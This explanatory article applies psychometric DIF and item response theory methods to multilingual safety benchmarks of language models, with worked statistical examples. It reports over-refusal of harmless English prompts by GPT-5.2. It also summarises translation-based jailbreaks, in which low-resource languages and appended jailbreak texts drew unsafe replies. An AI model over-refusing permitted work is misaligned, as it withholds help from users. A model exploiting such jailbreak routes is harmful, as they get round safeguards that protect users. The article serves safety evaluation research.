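# Differential item functioning in safety tests of language models across languages and dialects

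## What is differential item functioning, and how does it apply to a safety test?

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when test-takers from two groups have the same overall level of whatever the test measures but different chances of giving a particular response to a question. The idea comes from psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological testing, where it was first called "item bias". Psychometricians were concerned with fairness. When men and women, or Black and white candidates, scored differently on an admission or licensing exam, they wanted to know which questions produced the gap and whether there was a good reason for it. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, attributes the change of name to the politics of that debate, in which a neutral statistical term was easier to accept. Researchers later used DIF analysis to compare translated versions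 of the same test, and by 2026 some were applying it to language models that answer translated versions of the same benchmark.

Many safety tests of language models consist of harmful requests written in English and then translated. If a model refuses one of these requests in English but answers it in Swahili, it may be less safe in Swahili generally. The translation may also have changed what the request asks for. Or the score may mean something different in Swahili, for instance because the grader reads Swahili less well. The difference could also be due to chance, because a model picks its words partly at random and can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. A model with a 73% chance of refusing in both languages would still refuse in English and answer in Swahili on about one pair of tries in five. An analyst can't tell these explanations apart from a single pair of replies,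 but can separate some, though not all, of them with many prompts and many models.

### From pupils to models

An item is one test question, which in a safety test is one prompt that may exist in several language versions. The test-taker is a language model with fixed sampling settings, since the same model can behave less safely with more random sampling. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 such test-takers, ten times each. The prompts came from MultiJail, a public collection of requests meant to draw harmful answers out of models.

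The construct is the property that a test's makers want to measure, here resistance to harmful requests. Nobody can observe it directly, so an analyst uses a table of replies to estimate each test-taker's level on the construct. This level is called the latent trait and written θ.

The entries in that table depend on the kind of test. A jailbreak test scores whether a harmful prompt got an unsafe response. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model (a language model that scores the responses of others) grade each reply from 1, unsafe, to 5, a safe refusal, and counted 4 and 5 as safe. The jailbreak success rate is the share of prompts with an unsafe response. A refusal test scores whether the model declined. It can also use harmless requests, where declining is an error called over-refusal. The same refusal can therefore pass one test and fail another. For example, MultiJail contains a prompt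 that asks how to prevent criminals from using one's credit card details online. A refusal counts as safe there but would count as an error on a test of over-refusal. Honesty tests score the content of an answer, for example whether it is true or whether it matches what the model otherwise answers. The mathematics of DIF works for all of these tests once each reply is scored as pass or fail, but θ stands for something different in each.

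In a multilingual safety test, the same models usually answer every version, so the groups being compared are the language versions, not different sets of people as in a human exam. English is normally the reference group, or baseline, and Swahili would be a focal group, which is compared with it. The nearest human parallel is a study of bilinguals. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) describes one in which English-Hungarian bilinguals filled in anxiety questionnaires in both languages. It warns that bilinguals seldom represent the wider population, and that answering the first version can affect answers to the second. Giving a model each prompt in a fresh session avoids at least the second problem.

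*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) objects to giving language models tests whose questions and scoring were fitted to people. It compares an intelligence or personality test given to a model with a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may return a number even though the robot has no pulse. A jailbreak test is designed for models, so applying DIF analysis to it borrows only the statistical method from human testing. The paper's demand for evidence still applies, so someone has to show that models' replies reflect one trait in the same way in each language, and DIF analysis is one way to check that.

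### The one- and two-parameter models

Item response theory (IRT) gives the probability of a response from the test-taker's trait and the properties of the item. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or 1PL model, looks like this for a safety test:

P(safe) = σ(θ − β)

Here β is the difficulty of the prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difficult prompt is one to which few models respond safely, perhaps because it disguises the harm well. When the trait θ equals the difficulty, the probability of a safe response is 0.5. Both θ and β are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. A model whose trait is one logit above a prompt's difficulty has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of responding safely, or a probability of 0.73.

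Plotted against θ, the formula draws an S-shaped curve. It runs close to 0 for models far below the prompt's difficulty, climbs most steeply at θ = β, and flattens out just under 1. A harder prompt has the same curve further to the right. Under the 1PL model the curves of all prompts have exactly one shape, and that is often too strict, because some prompts separate safer models from less safe ones much more sharply than others do. The two-parameter or 2PL model adds a discrimination α for each prompt:

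P(safe) = σ(α(θ − β))

Raising α from 1 to 2 increases the probability of a safe response from 0.73 to 0.88 for a model one logit above the difficulty, and lowers it from 0.27 to 0.12 for a model one logit below. When α is near zero, the curve is nearly flat, so replies to the prompt give almost no information about which models are safer.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 2PL model because it did better on the usual criteria for weighing fit against complexity. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted both models, and a three-parameter version that allows for correct guesses, to about a hundred language models' answers to translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

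### One prompt in two languages

DIF now has an exact definition. An item is free of it when

P(safe | θ, English) = P(safe | θ, Swahili)

for every value of θ. Once the analyst knows the trait level, knowing the language adds nothing to the prediction. This condition is measurement invariance, which comes in weaker and stronger forms. Wells, in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, explains it with an instrument that estimates the perimeter of objects. If the instrument overestimates rectangles but gets circles right, nobody can interpret its reading without also knowing the shape. A prompt with DIF has the same defect: to infer anything about the model from its reply, one has to know which language the prompt was in.

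To find the DIF in a set of replies, Zhang and colleagues extend the 2PL model with terms for language:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The term γ is the extra difficulty that a language adds equally to all prompts. The term δ is one model's own departure from its English level in that language. The prompt shift, τ, measures DIF. It is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, beyond that language's overall effect. All three terms are zero in English by definition.

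Suppose a model has θ = 1, a prompt has α = 1 and an English difficulty of 0, and δ is zero. Suppose also that Swahili makes every prompt 0.3 logits harder, and this prompt a further 1.0 logit harder.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| English | σ(1 − 0) | 0.73 |
| Swahili, language effect only | σ(1 − 0.3) | 0.67 |
| Swahili, with the prompt shift added | σ(1 − 0.3 − 1.0) | 0.43 |

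Only the drop from 0.67 to 0.43 is DIF. The drop from 0.73 to 0.67 reflects the model's lower overall level in Swahili, which affects every prompt alike, and matching on level removes it from the comparison. On the Swahili test, this model performs like one with a trait of 0.7 on the English test. Such a model would respond safely to the prompt with probability 0.67, so we compare the observed 0.43 with that figure. Dhar and colleagues pose the same question when they ask whether an item still becomes noticeably harder or easier in translation after allowing for the fact that some languages are harder overall. The split between the overall shift of 0.3 and this prompt's own shift of 1.0 depends on having some anchor items, which are prompts that the analyst assumes behave identically in both languages.

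The shift in this example is uniform DIF, meaning that it is the same number of logits at every trait level. The Swahili curve has the same shape as the English one but lies further to the right. The gap in probability still varies with the trait level, so percentages alone can be misleading. A shift of one logit lowers the probability by 24 percentage points for the model in the table, but by only 4 points, from 0.98 to 0.94, for a very safe model with θ = 4. A large prompt shift can therefore be hard to see in the results of very safe models.

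Non-uniform DIF changes with the trait level, and arises when a prompt discriminates differently in the two languages. Suppose a prompt has a difficulty of 0 in both languages, but α is 1 in English and 0.5 in Swahili. A model at θ = 2 then responds safely with probability 0.88 in English and 0.73 in Swahili. For a model at θ = −2, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.27. The curves cross, so the Swahili version is harder for safe models and easier for unsafe ones, and a comparison that averages over all models could miss the difference.

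The equation of Zhang and colleagues gives each prompt a single discrimination, α, for all languages, so τ measures only uniform DIF. Yet Dhar and colleagues found that languages agree less on the discrimination of mathematics questions than on their difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that all languages rank the items identically and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the 2PL difficulties scored 0.53 across eleven languages and the discriminations 0.19. Harmful prompts may behave differently from mathematics questions, but a small τ is weak evidence that a prompt works the same way in two languages.

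### Why total scores cannot settle it

A real difference between groups in the trait itself is called impact. Wells illustrates it with two groups that have an identical curve for an item but differ in average proficiency. The more proficient group gets the item right more often, even though nothing is wrong with the item. (Zumbo uses "item impact" more narrowly, for DIF that arises from a true difference in the ability that the item measures.) If models really are less resistant to harmful requests in Swahili across the whole range of prompts, that is impact, and every prompt will have a lower rate of safe responses in Swahili even though none of them has DIF.

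So a gap in total scores does not imply DIF, and the absence of a gap does not rule it out. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for designers of biology tests, gives an example of each. In real data from a test on homeostasis, the groups' totals differed although the items showed no bias. In a simulated data set, two groups had exactly the same distribution of totals although some items put one of them at a disadvantage. The second case can also occur in a safety test. A model with θ = 0 responds safely to a prompt of difficulty 0 with probability 0.5. Suppose two prompts have difficulty 0 in English, but in Swahili one is a logit harder and the other a logit easier. The probabilities in Swahili are then 0.27 and 0.73. In both languages the expected number of safe responses is one out of two, a jailbreak success rate of 50%, even though both prompts have DIF.

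### DIF is a finding, bias is a judgement

Bias is a broader concept than DIF. In *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*, van de Vijver classifies the biases of cross-cultural research by whether the nuisance factor lies in the construct, the instrument as a whole, or single items.

Construct bias means that the construct, what a test is meant to measure, differs between groups. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of filial piety, or being a good son or daughter. Children in Chinese societies have more and different obligations to their parents than Western children, so a questionnaire built on the Western conception leaves out part of the Chinese one. A safety test written around one country's idea of a harmful request could have the same fault. Comparing its prompts one by one would not reveal which prompts are missing.

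Method bias comes from the way a test is carried out. Scottish and Zambian children sorted miniature models of animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children did better when sorting photographs of the models. In a multilingual safety test, the most likely source is the grading. Van de Vijver and Tanzer point out that method bias often affects all the items of a test and so shifts the average. DIF analysis is weakest at detecting this kind of bias. If a judge model graded every Swahili reply more harshly by the same amount, the whole effect would go into γ. The result is the same whether models are 0.3 logits less safe in a language or the test is 0.3 logits harder to pass in it, because (θ − 0.3) − β and θ − (β + 0.3) are equal, so separating the two requires outside evidence. Zhang and colleagues had two people regrade 300 replies, and they agreed with the judge model on safe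 or unsafe in 93 to 97% of cases. That is reassuring, although native speakers read only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies; for the other foreign languages, including Swahili, the graders relied on Google Translate.

Item bias is the kind of bias that DIF analysis can detect. An English test asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live, and the Swedish version said "swimming feet", which nearly gives away the answer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar error in MultiJail, where a request about how to hot-wire a car had become one about how to warm a car. A model's answer to the altered request is not evidence about its resistance to harmful requests. Van de Vijver and Tanzer add that bias depends on which groups are compared, so a test can be biased between Germans and Japanese but not between Germans and Danes. Similarly, a prompt may function differently in English and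 Swahili but the same way in English and Italian.

Van de Vijver and Tanzer use "item bias" and "differential item functioning" (DIF) as synonyms. The testing organisation ETS distinguishes between them, which is more helpful here. Zieky (2003) writes in *A DIF Primer*, ETS's guide for lay readers, that no statistic can determine whether a question is biased. A question is unfair only if the DIF is caused by something unrelated to what the question is supposed to measure, and finding the cause takes human judgement. In his example, women find a question about breast cancer on a licensing exam for nurses easier than men of the same overall level do. The question is fair if all nurses ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair on a test of general knowledge.

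Zieky's second reason for caution is that the matching is never perfect. On a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry, the total score matches people mainly on algebra, so the geometry questions may show DIF simply because the groups differ in geometry. A safety test with many prompts about fraud and a few about weapons would have the same problem if models were weaker on weapons in only one language.

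The nursing example has a counterpart in safety testing. A prompt about poisoning might be translated faultlessly into Swahili, yet models might still answer it because their safety training contained hardly any Swahili text about poisons. The prompt shift would be large, but it would be caused by a gap in the models' resistance to harmful requests, which the test is meant to find. An analyst who deleted the prompt as biased would be discarding evidence of that gap.

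## What do raw comparisons show about safety gaps between languages?

In a raw comparison, researchers give a model harmful prompts in two languages and subtract one unsafe rate from the other. Three groups did this in 2023 and found that models gave more unsafe answers outside English, often in languages with little text on the web. Later tests also find gaps, but these are much less closely related to the amount of available text, and a few models do worst in English.

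### The 2023 findings

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, which combines 15 English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 with 300 from a collection published by Anthropic. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages. The paper classed languages as high-resource if they made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if they made up less than 0.1%. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 answered every prompt, Google Translate put the replies into English, and GPT-4 graded them.

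| Unsafe replies | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

For both models, the low-resource languages drew about three times as many unsafe replies as the high-resource ones. With GPT-4, each of the three low-resource languages had a higher unsafe rate than any medium- or high-resource language. With ChatGPT, most of the gap comes from Bengali, which had an unsafe rate of 28%. Swahili had a rate of 7.9%, the same as Vietnamese, which is classed as high-resource. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's low-resource average would be about 8.3%, below the medium-resource average. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. For example, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to two of the 315 prompts in English and seven in Chinese.

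The gap also depended on the attack. When Deng and colleagues added a popular English jailbreak text to each prompt, ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to about 80% at every resource level. When they translated the jailbreak text as well, the average unsafe rate fell from 81% to 59%, and it fell most in the low-resource languages. They suspect the model did not fully understand the translated instructions. If so, a model can look safer in a language because it is worse at that language.

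*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a larger test set that covers ten widely spoken languages. It has 2,800 prompts per language, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. Most of the prompts come from a Chinese safety test and were machine-translated, then corrected by professional translators. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the other languages. Bengali was again the worst, at 37.4%. Google's PaLM 2 had a smaller gap, with an unsafe rate of 10.3% in English and an average of 18.7% in the other languages. Its worst language was Japanese.

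*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported that harmful prompts translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards nearly 80% of the time, according to the summary in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026).

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the gaps depend partly on how a model is trained. When Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on just 500 example prompts and replies across ten languages, its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, but it also became less accurate on ordinary tasks.

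### Gaps in later models

*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) presents M-ALERT, a safety test with about 15,000 prompts each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Three systems translated each prompt, and a program that estimates translation quality selected the best version. Meta's Llama Guard 3 judged the responses of 39 models. For most of the ten models that the paper examined closely, overall safety scores in the five languages were within about three percentage points of each other.

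The gaps between languages were far larger within single categories. Llama 3 gave safe replies to all the English prompts about tax crime but to only 68% of the Italian ones. On propaganda, Llama 3.1 scored 55% in English and 97% in German.

Friedrich and colleagues also counted how often a model got the same verdict on the same prompt in all five languages. QwQ-32B scored 97 to 98% in every language but got the same verdict in all five on only 89% of prompts. Its five unsafe rates add up to about 11%, so its unsafe replies must have fallen on largely different prompts in each language. DIF in many prompts could produce this pattern, but so could chance. A model that refuses a prompt nine times in ten would sometimes get different verdicts across five runs in English alone. The right baseline is therefore the match between repeated runs in a single language, not the 100% that Friedrich and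 colleagues suggest one might expect. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the mismatch is due to language.

An example from Friedrich and colleagues shows how hard it is to rule out translation as the cause of a gap. Llama 3.1 complied with an English request for a fake news article about Donald Trump by writing a joke about burgers, but refused the German version. Friedrich and colleagues checked the translation manually and judged it accurate. But the German prompt asks for a "gefälschten Artikel", which is closer to "forged article" and lacks the word "news". The English wording suggests satire in a way that the German does not, so the model may have been answering two different requests.

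In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid literal translation. Their test has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, from English and Chinese to Hungarian, Malay and Bengali. Some are translations, some are adaptations to local names, laws and customs, and some are texts that native speakers wrote online. The effort spent on adaptation seems justified, because in samples of 500 prompts, plain translation by a language model contained errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. Automatic revision followed by human editing cut these rates to 12% and 3%.

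Ning and colleagues report that most models do significantly better in English, but their table of results supports this for only four of the nine models. One of the four, GPT-4o, had a vulnerability score (lower is better) of 15.6 in English and 30.5 in Hungarian, its worst language. It also did worse in Korean and Chinese than in Bengali. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English and 5.9 in Thai, but it was also oversensitive to harmless prompts in Thai, so the lower score is not a clear win for Thai.

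These scores are harder to compare across languages than the MultiJail rates. The vulnerability score averages how often a model gives unsafe replies with how well it picks out unsafe prompts in a multiple-choice question. The native prompts also differ from language to language. They are more realistic than translations, but we can't use a Hungarian prompt with no English counterpart to test whether models treat the same request differently in the two languages. A higher Hungarian score may just mean the Hungarian prompts were harder.

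### 169 refusals in English, none in Swahili

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 pairs of prompts in English and Swahili. The models had to complete sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, and GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person".

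The prompts were harmless, so these refusals are over-refusals, and GPT-5.2 behaved better in Swahili by that measure. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng conclude that speakers of less-resourced languages get weaker protection. That may well be true, but the experiment included no prompts that a model should have refused. A model that had lost the ability to refuse in Swahili would produce this result, and so would one that overreacts to certain English words but still refuses harmful requests in Swahili.

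The paper's further claim that the difference in refusals has nothing to do with translation quality is too strong. The Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, and native speakers found errors throughout, including a literal rendering of "mixed-race" and an invented word for "Sikh". Scattered errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 169 to zero, but they could account for part of it. The grading is also a weak point, because the paper explains how a judge model classified stereotypes and sentiment but not how refusals were identified. A method that recognised refusals mainly by English phrases would miss Swahili ones.

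The same study shows that two languages can have similar overall rates but differ on a particular topic. The judge found stereotypes in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 44.8% of its Swahili ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. For prompts about race and ethnicity, however, the rate was 39% in English and 51% in Swahili.

### Which languages researchers study

The languages that cause the most concern have the least evidence. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and half of them did not name the language they studied. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Languages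 such as Swahili mostly appeared as one of many in a large comparison, which makes it hard to examine individual prompts in detail.

Developers published little on the subject either. Yong and colleagues found system reports for 24 of the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Twenty of these models supported many languages, but only 5 reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

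*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published up to June 2025. The datasets covered 111 languages, but unevenly. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appeared in one each. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, and under 8% included a language with almost no digital text. The review had to count all varieties of a language as one because many studies do not report which variety they used.

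This imbalance exists partly because safety is easier to measure in some languages than in others. Friedrich and colleagues chose M-ALERT's five languages because good judge models and translation systems existed for them. That makes the comparisons more trustworthy, but limits them to languages in which one would expect models to be fairly safe. Translation and grading are less reliable in Bengali and Javanese, where the 2023 gaps were large.

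### When two rates are comparable

Two of the 2023 tests produced opposite results for Vicuna, an open chat model with no safety training of its own. In XSafety, it gave unsafe replies to 6% of English prompts and 82% of Bengali ones. In MultiJail, the figures were 57% for English and 23% for Bengali, which makes Bengali appear safer.

The prompts differ between the tests, but much of the contradiction probably comes from the scoring. MultiJail has a third category, "invalid", for irrelevant or incoherent replies, and 75% of Vicuna's Bengali replies were invalid. XSafety's judge could only label a reply safe or unsafe. Excluding invalid replies from the MultiJail figures changes the unsafe rate to 60% in English and 93% in Bengali, which reverses the order of the two languages.

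An incoherent reply to a harmful request has no obviously correct safety score, because it does no harm but also doesn't show that the model resisted the request. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, gives such replies a low safety score. How they are scored matters especially for weaker models. In one example from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a Mistral model declined in English to help find a buyer for stolen goods, but failed to understand the same request in Swahili.

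*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that are jointly sufficient for comparing attack success rates, its term for jailbreak success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its quantity. The paper makes this argument for comparisons between models and between attack methods, but it also applies to comparisons between languages.

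Studies often break the first condition by counting success differently. If an attack works on 1% of tries, an attacker who makes 392 tries has a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published study that compared one attack's best-of-392 success rate with another's single-try rate. Multilingual tests can also produce rates that are correct but not comparable. GPT-4's unsafe rate in MultiJail averaged 6.0% over the nine translated languages, but it was 27.3% when a prompt counted as a success if it worked in any of them.

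The second condition fails when the judge makes more mistakes in one language than in the other. Let p be the true share of unsafe replies, h the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is then

measured rate = h × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 5% of prompts in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches 90% of them in each language. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of safe replies in English and 10% in Swahili, the measured unsafe rates are 5.5% and 14%. This gap of about 8.5 points is close to the one MultiJail found between high- and low-resource languages for ChatGPT, even though the model in this example is equally safe in both languages. When unsafe replies are rare, false alarms cause most of the error in the measured rate because there are many more safe replies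 to misclassify.

Two models with the same true rate can get different measured rates even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The gap arises because the judge's errors mostly raise the measured rate for one model and mostly lower it for the other.

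There is some evidence that judges vary in this way. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng tested their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on social media posts with known labels. It detected whether a post described a source of stress with 90% accuracy in English and 82% in Swahili, although poor machine translation may explain part of the drop. Wang and colleagues had people check 100 replies on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed as judges. GPT-4 was wrong on 76 of them, mostly because it flagged safe replies as unsafe. GPT-4 was also the judge for MultiJail, where Deng and colleagues found that it agreed closely with human graders. But both read the replies in machine translation, so translation errors could have misled both.

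A jailbreak success rate in one language therefore mixes at least five factors. The table relates them to the terms of the IRT model with language effects.

| Source | How it can change the rate | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its resistance to harmful requests differs, in general or in this language | θ and δ |
| Prompt | Some requests are harder to refuse in any language | β |
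| Language | Every prompt becomes harder or easier | γ |
| Translation | A particular request changes its meaning or tone | τ |
| Scorer | The judge misreads replies | No term of its own; a uniform error goes into γ, an error on particular prompts into τ |

Using the same prompts in both languages removes only the second source, and only if the translations are good.

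## How do the main methods detect DIF?

To find DIF in a prompt, an analyst compares replies from test-takers at the same level in both languages. The main methods differ in how they match test-takers. Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression match on a counted score, usually a model's number of safe responses on the whole test in that language. Lord's chi-square and the IRT likelihood-ratio test match on an estimate of the trait θ. SIBTEST matches on a counted score corrected for chance error.

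### Mantel–Haenszel

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their method in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test questions. The analyst counts each model's safe responses in each language and uses each count to place the model in a score band for that language. A model with 290 safe responses in English and 270 in Swahili may fall in a lower band for Swahili. The analyst then compares its Swahili replies with English replies from models that scored about 270 in English, which removes the language's overall effect from the comparison.

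Here is an invented example for one prompt. Twenty models per language fall in each of two score bands.

| Score band | English, safe / unsafe | Swahili, safe / unsafe | Odds in English | Odds in Swahili | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 / 10 | 5 / 15 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| High | 18 / 2 | 15 / 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

In both bands, the odds of a safe response are three times as high in English. Real bands rarely agree so neatly, so the method pools them into one common odds ratio:

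common odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

Here A and B are the numbers of safe and unsafe English replies in a band, C and D are the same counts for Swahili, N is the total number of replies in the band, and Σ sums over the bands. The low band adds 10 × 15 / 40 = 3.75 to the numerator and 10 × 5 / 40 = 1.25 to the denominator. The high band adds 2.25 and 0.75. The ratio is 6 / 2 = 3.0. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

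The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the prompt is about 1.1 logits harder in Swahili for models with the same score. This difference estimates the prompt shift τ under the 1PL model, but τ multiplied by the prompt's discrimination α under the 2PL model, which matters when we classify the result.

The significance test compares the number of safe English replies with the number we'd expect if language made no difference. In the low band, 15 of the 40 replies are safe and half of the 40 are in English, so we expect 7.5 safe English replies. In the high band we expect 16.5, for a total of 24. The table has 28. The Mantel–Haenszel chi-square is (|28 − 24| − 0.5)² divided by the variance of the count, which is 3.88 here. This gives 3.15, short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.08). Without the 0.5, a standard correction for small counts, the statistic would be 4.12,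 which is significant (p = 0.04). The calculation treats all 80 replies as independent, although in a safety test the same models usually answer in both languages.

Pooling the bands makes the method poor at detecting non-uniform DIF. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) notes that Mantel–Haenszel was not designed to detect it. Suppose the counts for another prompt were 5/15 in the low band and 15/5 in the high band in English, but 10/10 in both bands in Swahili. The prompt separates safer from less safe models in English but not in Swahili. The odds ratio is 1/3 in the low band and 3 in the high band, but the common odds ratio is 1.0, so an analyst who relied on Mantel–Haenszel would pass this prompt as free of DIF.

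The method also needs a mix of safe and unsafe replies. If every model refuses a prompt in English, B is zero in every band, so the denominator is zero and the odds ratio is undefined. This is common in safety tests because most replies are safe. When Zhang and colleagues ran Mantel–Haenszel on their jailbreak data, about 32% of prompt-language combinations gave no result because score bands were empty or nearly empty.

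### The ETS classes

ETS reports Mantel–Haenszel results on its own scale, as D = −2.35 × ln(common odds ratio). The factor 2.35 converts logits to the units ETS uses for question difficulty, and the minus sign makes D negative when the item is harder for the focal group. In the example, D = −2.35 × ln 3 = −2.58. ETS sorts items into three classes by the absolute value of D.

| Class | Rule | Limit in logits |
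|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | D below 1.0, or not significantly different from 0 | 0.43 |
| B, slight to moderate | Everything between A and C | |
| C, moderate to large | D of at least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1.0 | 0.64 |

The invented prompt is in class A because its chi-square of 3.15 isn't significant, even though its D of −2.58 is large enough for class C. Without the correction of 0.5, the prompt would be in class B. It still wouldn't be in C, because the standard error of D is about 1.3, so the true D could easily be below 1.0 in absolute value. With four times as many models and the same proportions, D would still be −2.58, but its standard error would be half as large and the prompt would be in class C.

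So class A can mean either that the DIF is small or that there were too few test-takers to establish DIF. This is a problem in human testing too. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the rule for class C often has low detection rates even in large samples.

Zhang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because a worst-case version of the scheme put almost every prompt in their data into class C. They explain that the limits of 1.0 and 1.5 were calibrated for small effects, while their overall language effects reached about 0.7 logits. Discrimination probably contributed as well. The log odds ratio between matched models is the discrimination α times the prompt shift τ, and α averaged 2.72 in their data. At that value, a shift of only 0.23 logits reaches the 0.64 limit for class C. A limit that makes sense for exam questions can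 therefore be far too low for prompts that discriminate sharply, and analysts shouldn't use the classes in safety tests without checking the limits.

### Logistic regression

Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed logistic regression for DIF in 1990. It replaces the score bands with an equation, so it can use every value of the score and test for non-uniform DIF. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, sets it out as three nested models, each of which adds one term to the one before:

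Model 0: ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁T

Model 1: ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂G

Model 2: ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂G + b₃(T × G)

P is the probability of a safe response to the prompt. T is the matching score, normally the total on the test, and G is the group (0 for English, 1 for Swahili). In Model 0, P depends only on T. Model 1 adds b₂ to allow for uniform DIF, and Model 2 also adds b₃ to allow for non-uniform DIF.

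We can fit Model 2 to the invented prompt by setting T to 0 in the low band and 1 in the high band.

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 0 | In the low band in English, the odds of a safe response are even |
| b₁ | 2.20 | Moving to the high band multiplies the odds by 9 |
| b₂ | −1.10 | Swahili divides the odds by 3 |
| b₃ | 0 | Swahili has the same effect in both bands |

The coefficient b₂ is minus the logarithm of the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, so the two methods agree on the size of the DIF. For the prompt that Mantel–Haenszel missed, b₃ would be −2.20, and a test of b₃ gives a chi-square of 5.41 (p = 0.02). Some software reverses the signs. For example, *LRDIF_ES* (Fu and Monfils, 2016) models the probability of a wrong answer and codes the reference group as 1.

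To test for DIF, the analyst checks whether a larger model fits the data significantly better than a smaller one. Comparing Models 0 and 1 tests for uniform DIF, comparing Models 1 and 2 tests for non-uniform DIF, and comparing Models 0 and 2 tests for both at once. For the invented prompt, the uniform test gives a chi-square of 4.31 (p = 0.04). The combined test gives the same chi-square because b₃ is zero, but it tests two coefficients instead of one, so p rises to 0.12. Swaminathan and Rogers originally proposed the combined test, but it is less powerful when the analyst knows which type of DIF to look for.

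In Paek's larger simulations, the separate tests also detected DIF slightly more often than the combined one in every condition. The simulations used a 41-item test, 100 to 500 people per group and 1,000 simulated data sets per condition. Paek also compared three ways of computing the tests. The likelihood-ratio test uses the difference in fit, as above, the score test needs only the smaller model, and the Wald test divides a coefficient by its standard error. The first two did better than the Wald test, which Swaminathan and Rogers had used. For uniform DIF, the score test is nearly the same as Mantel–Haenszel. In the invented example, it gives 4.22, compared with 4.12 for Mantel–Haenszel without the correction.

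Logistic regression can also use more information than Mantel–Haenszel. An analyst can add other properties of the test-takers to all three regression models, such as whether a language model reasons before it answers. Zumbo (1999), in *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)*, extended the approach to graded scores, so an analyst could use a judge's marks from 1 to 5 without first reducing them to safe and unsafe. The extended version models the probability of getting a given mark or a lower one. Using graded marks may add little in a jailbreak test, because judges mostly give the extreme marks. Zhang and colleagues fitted a graded IRT model and found that it ranked the test-takers almost as the simpler models did.

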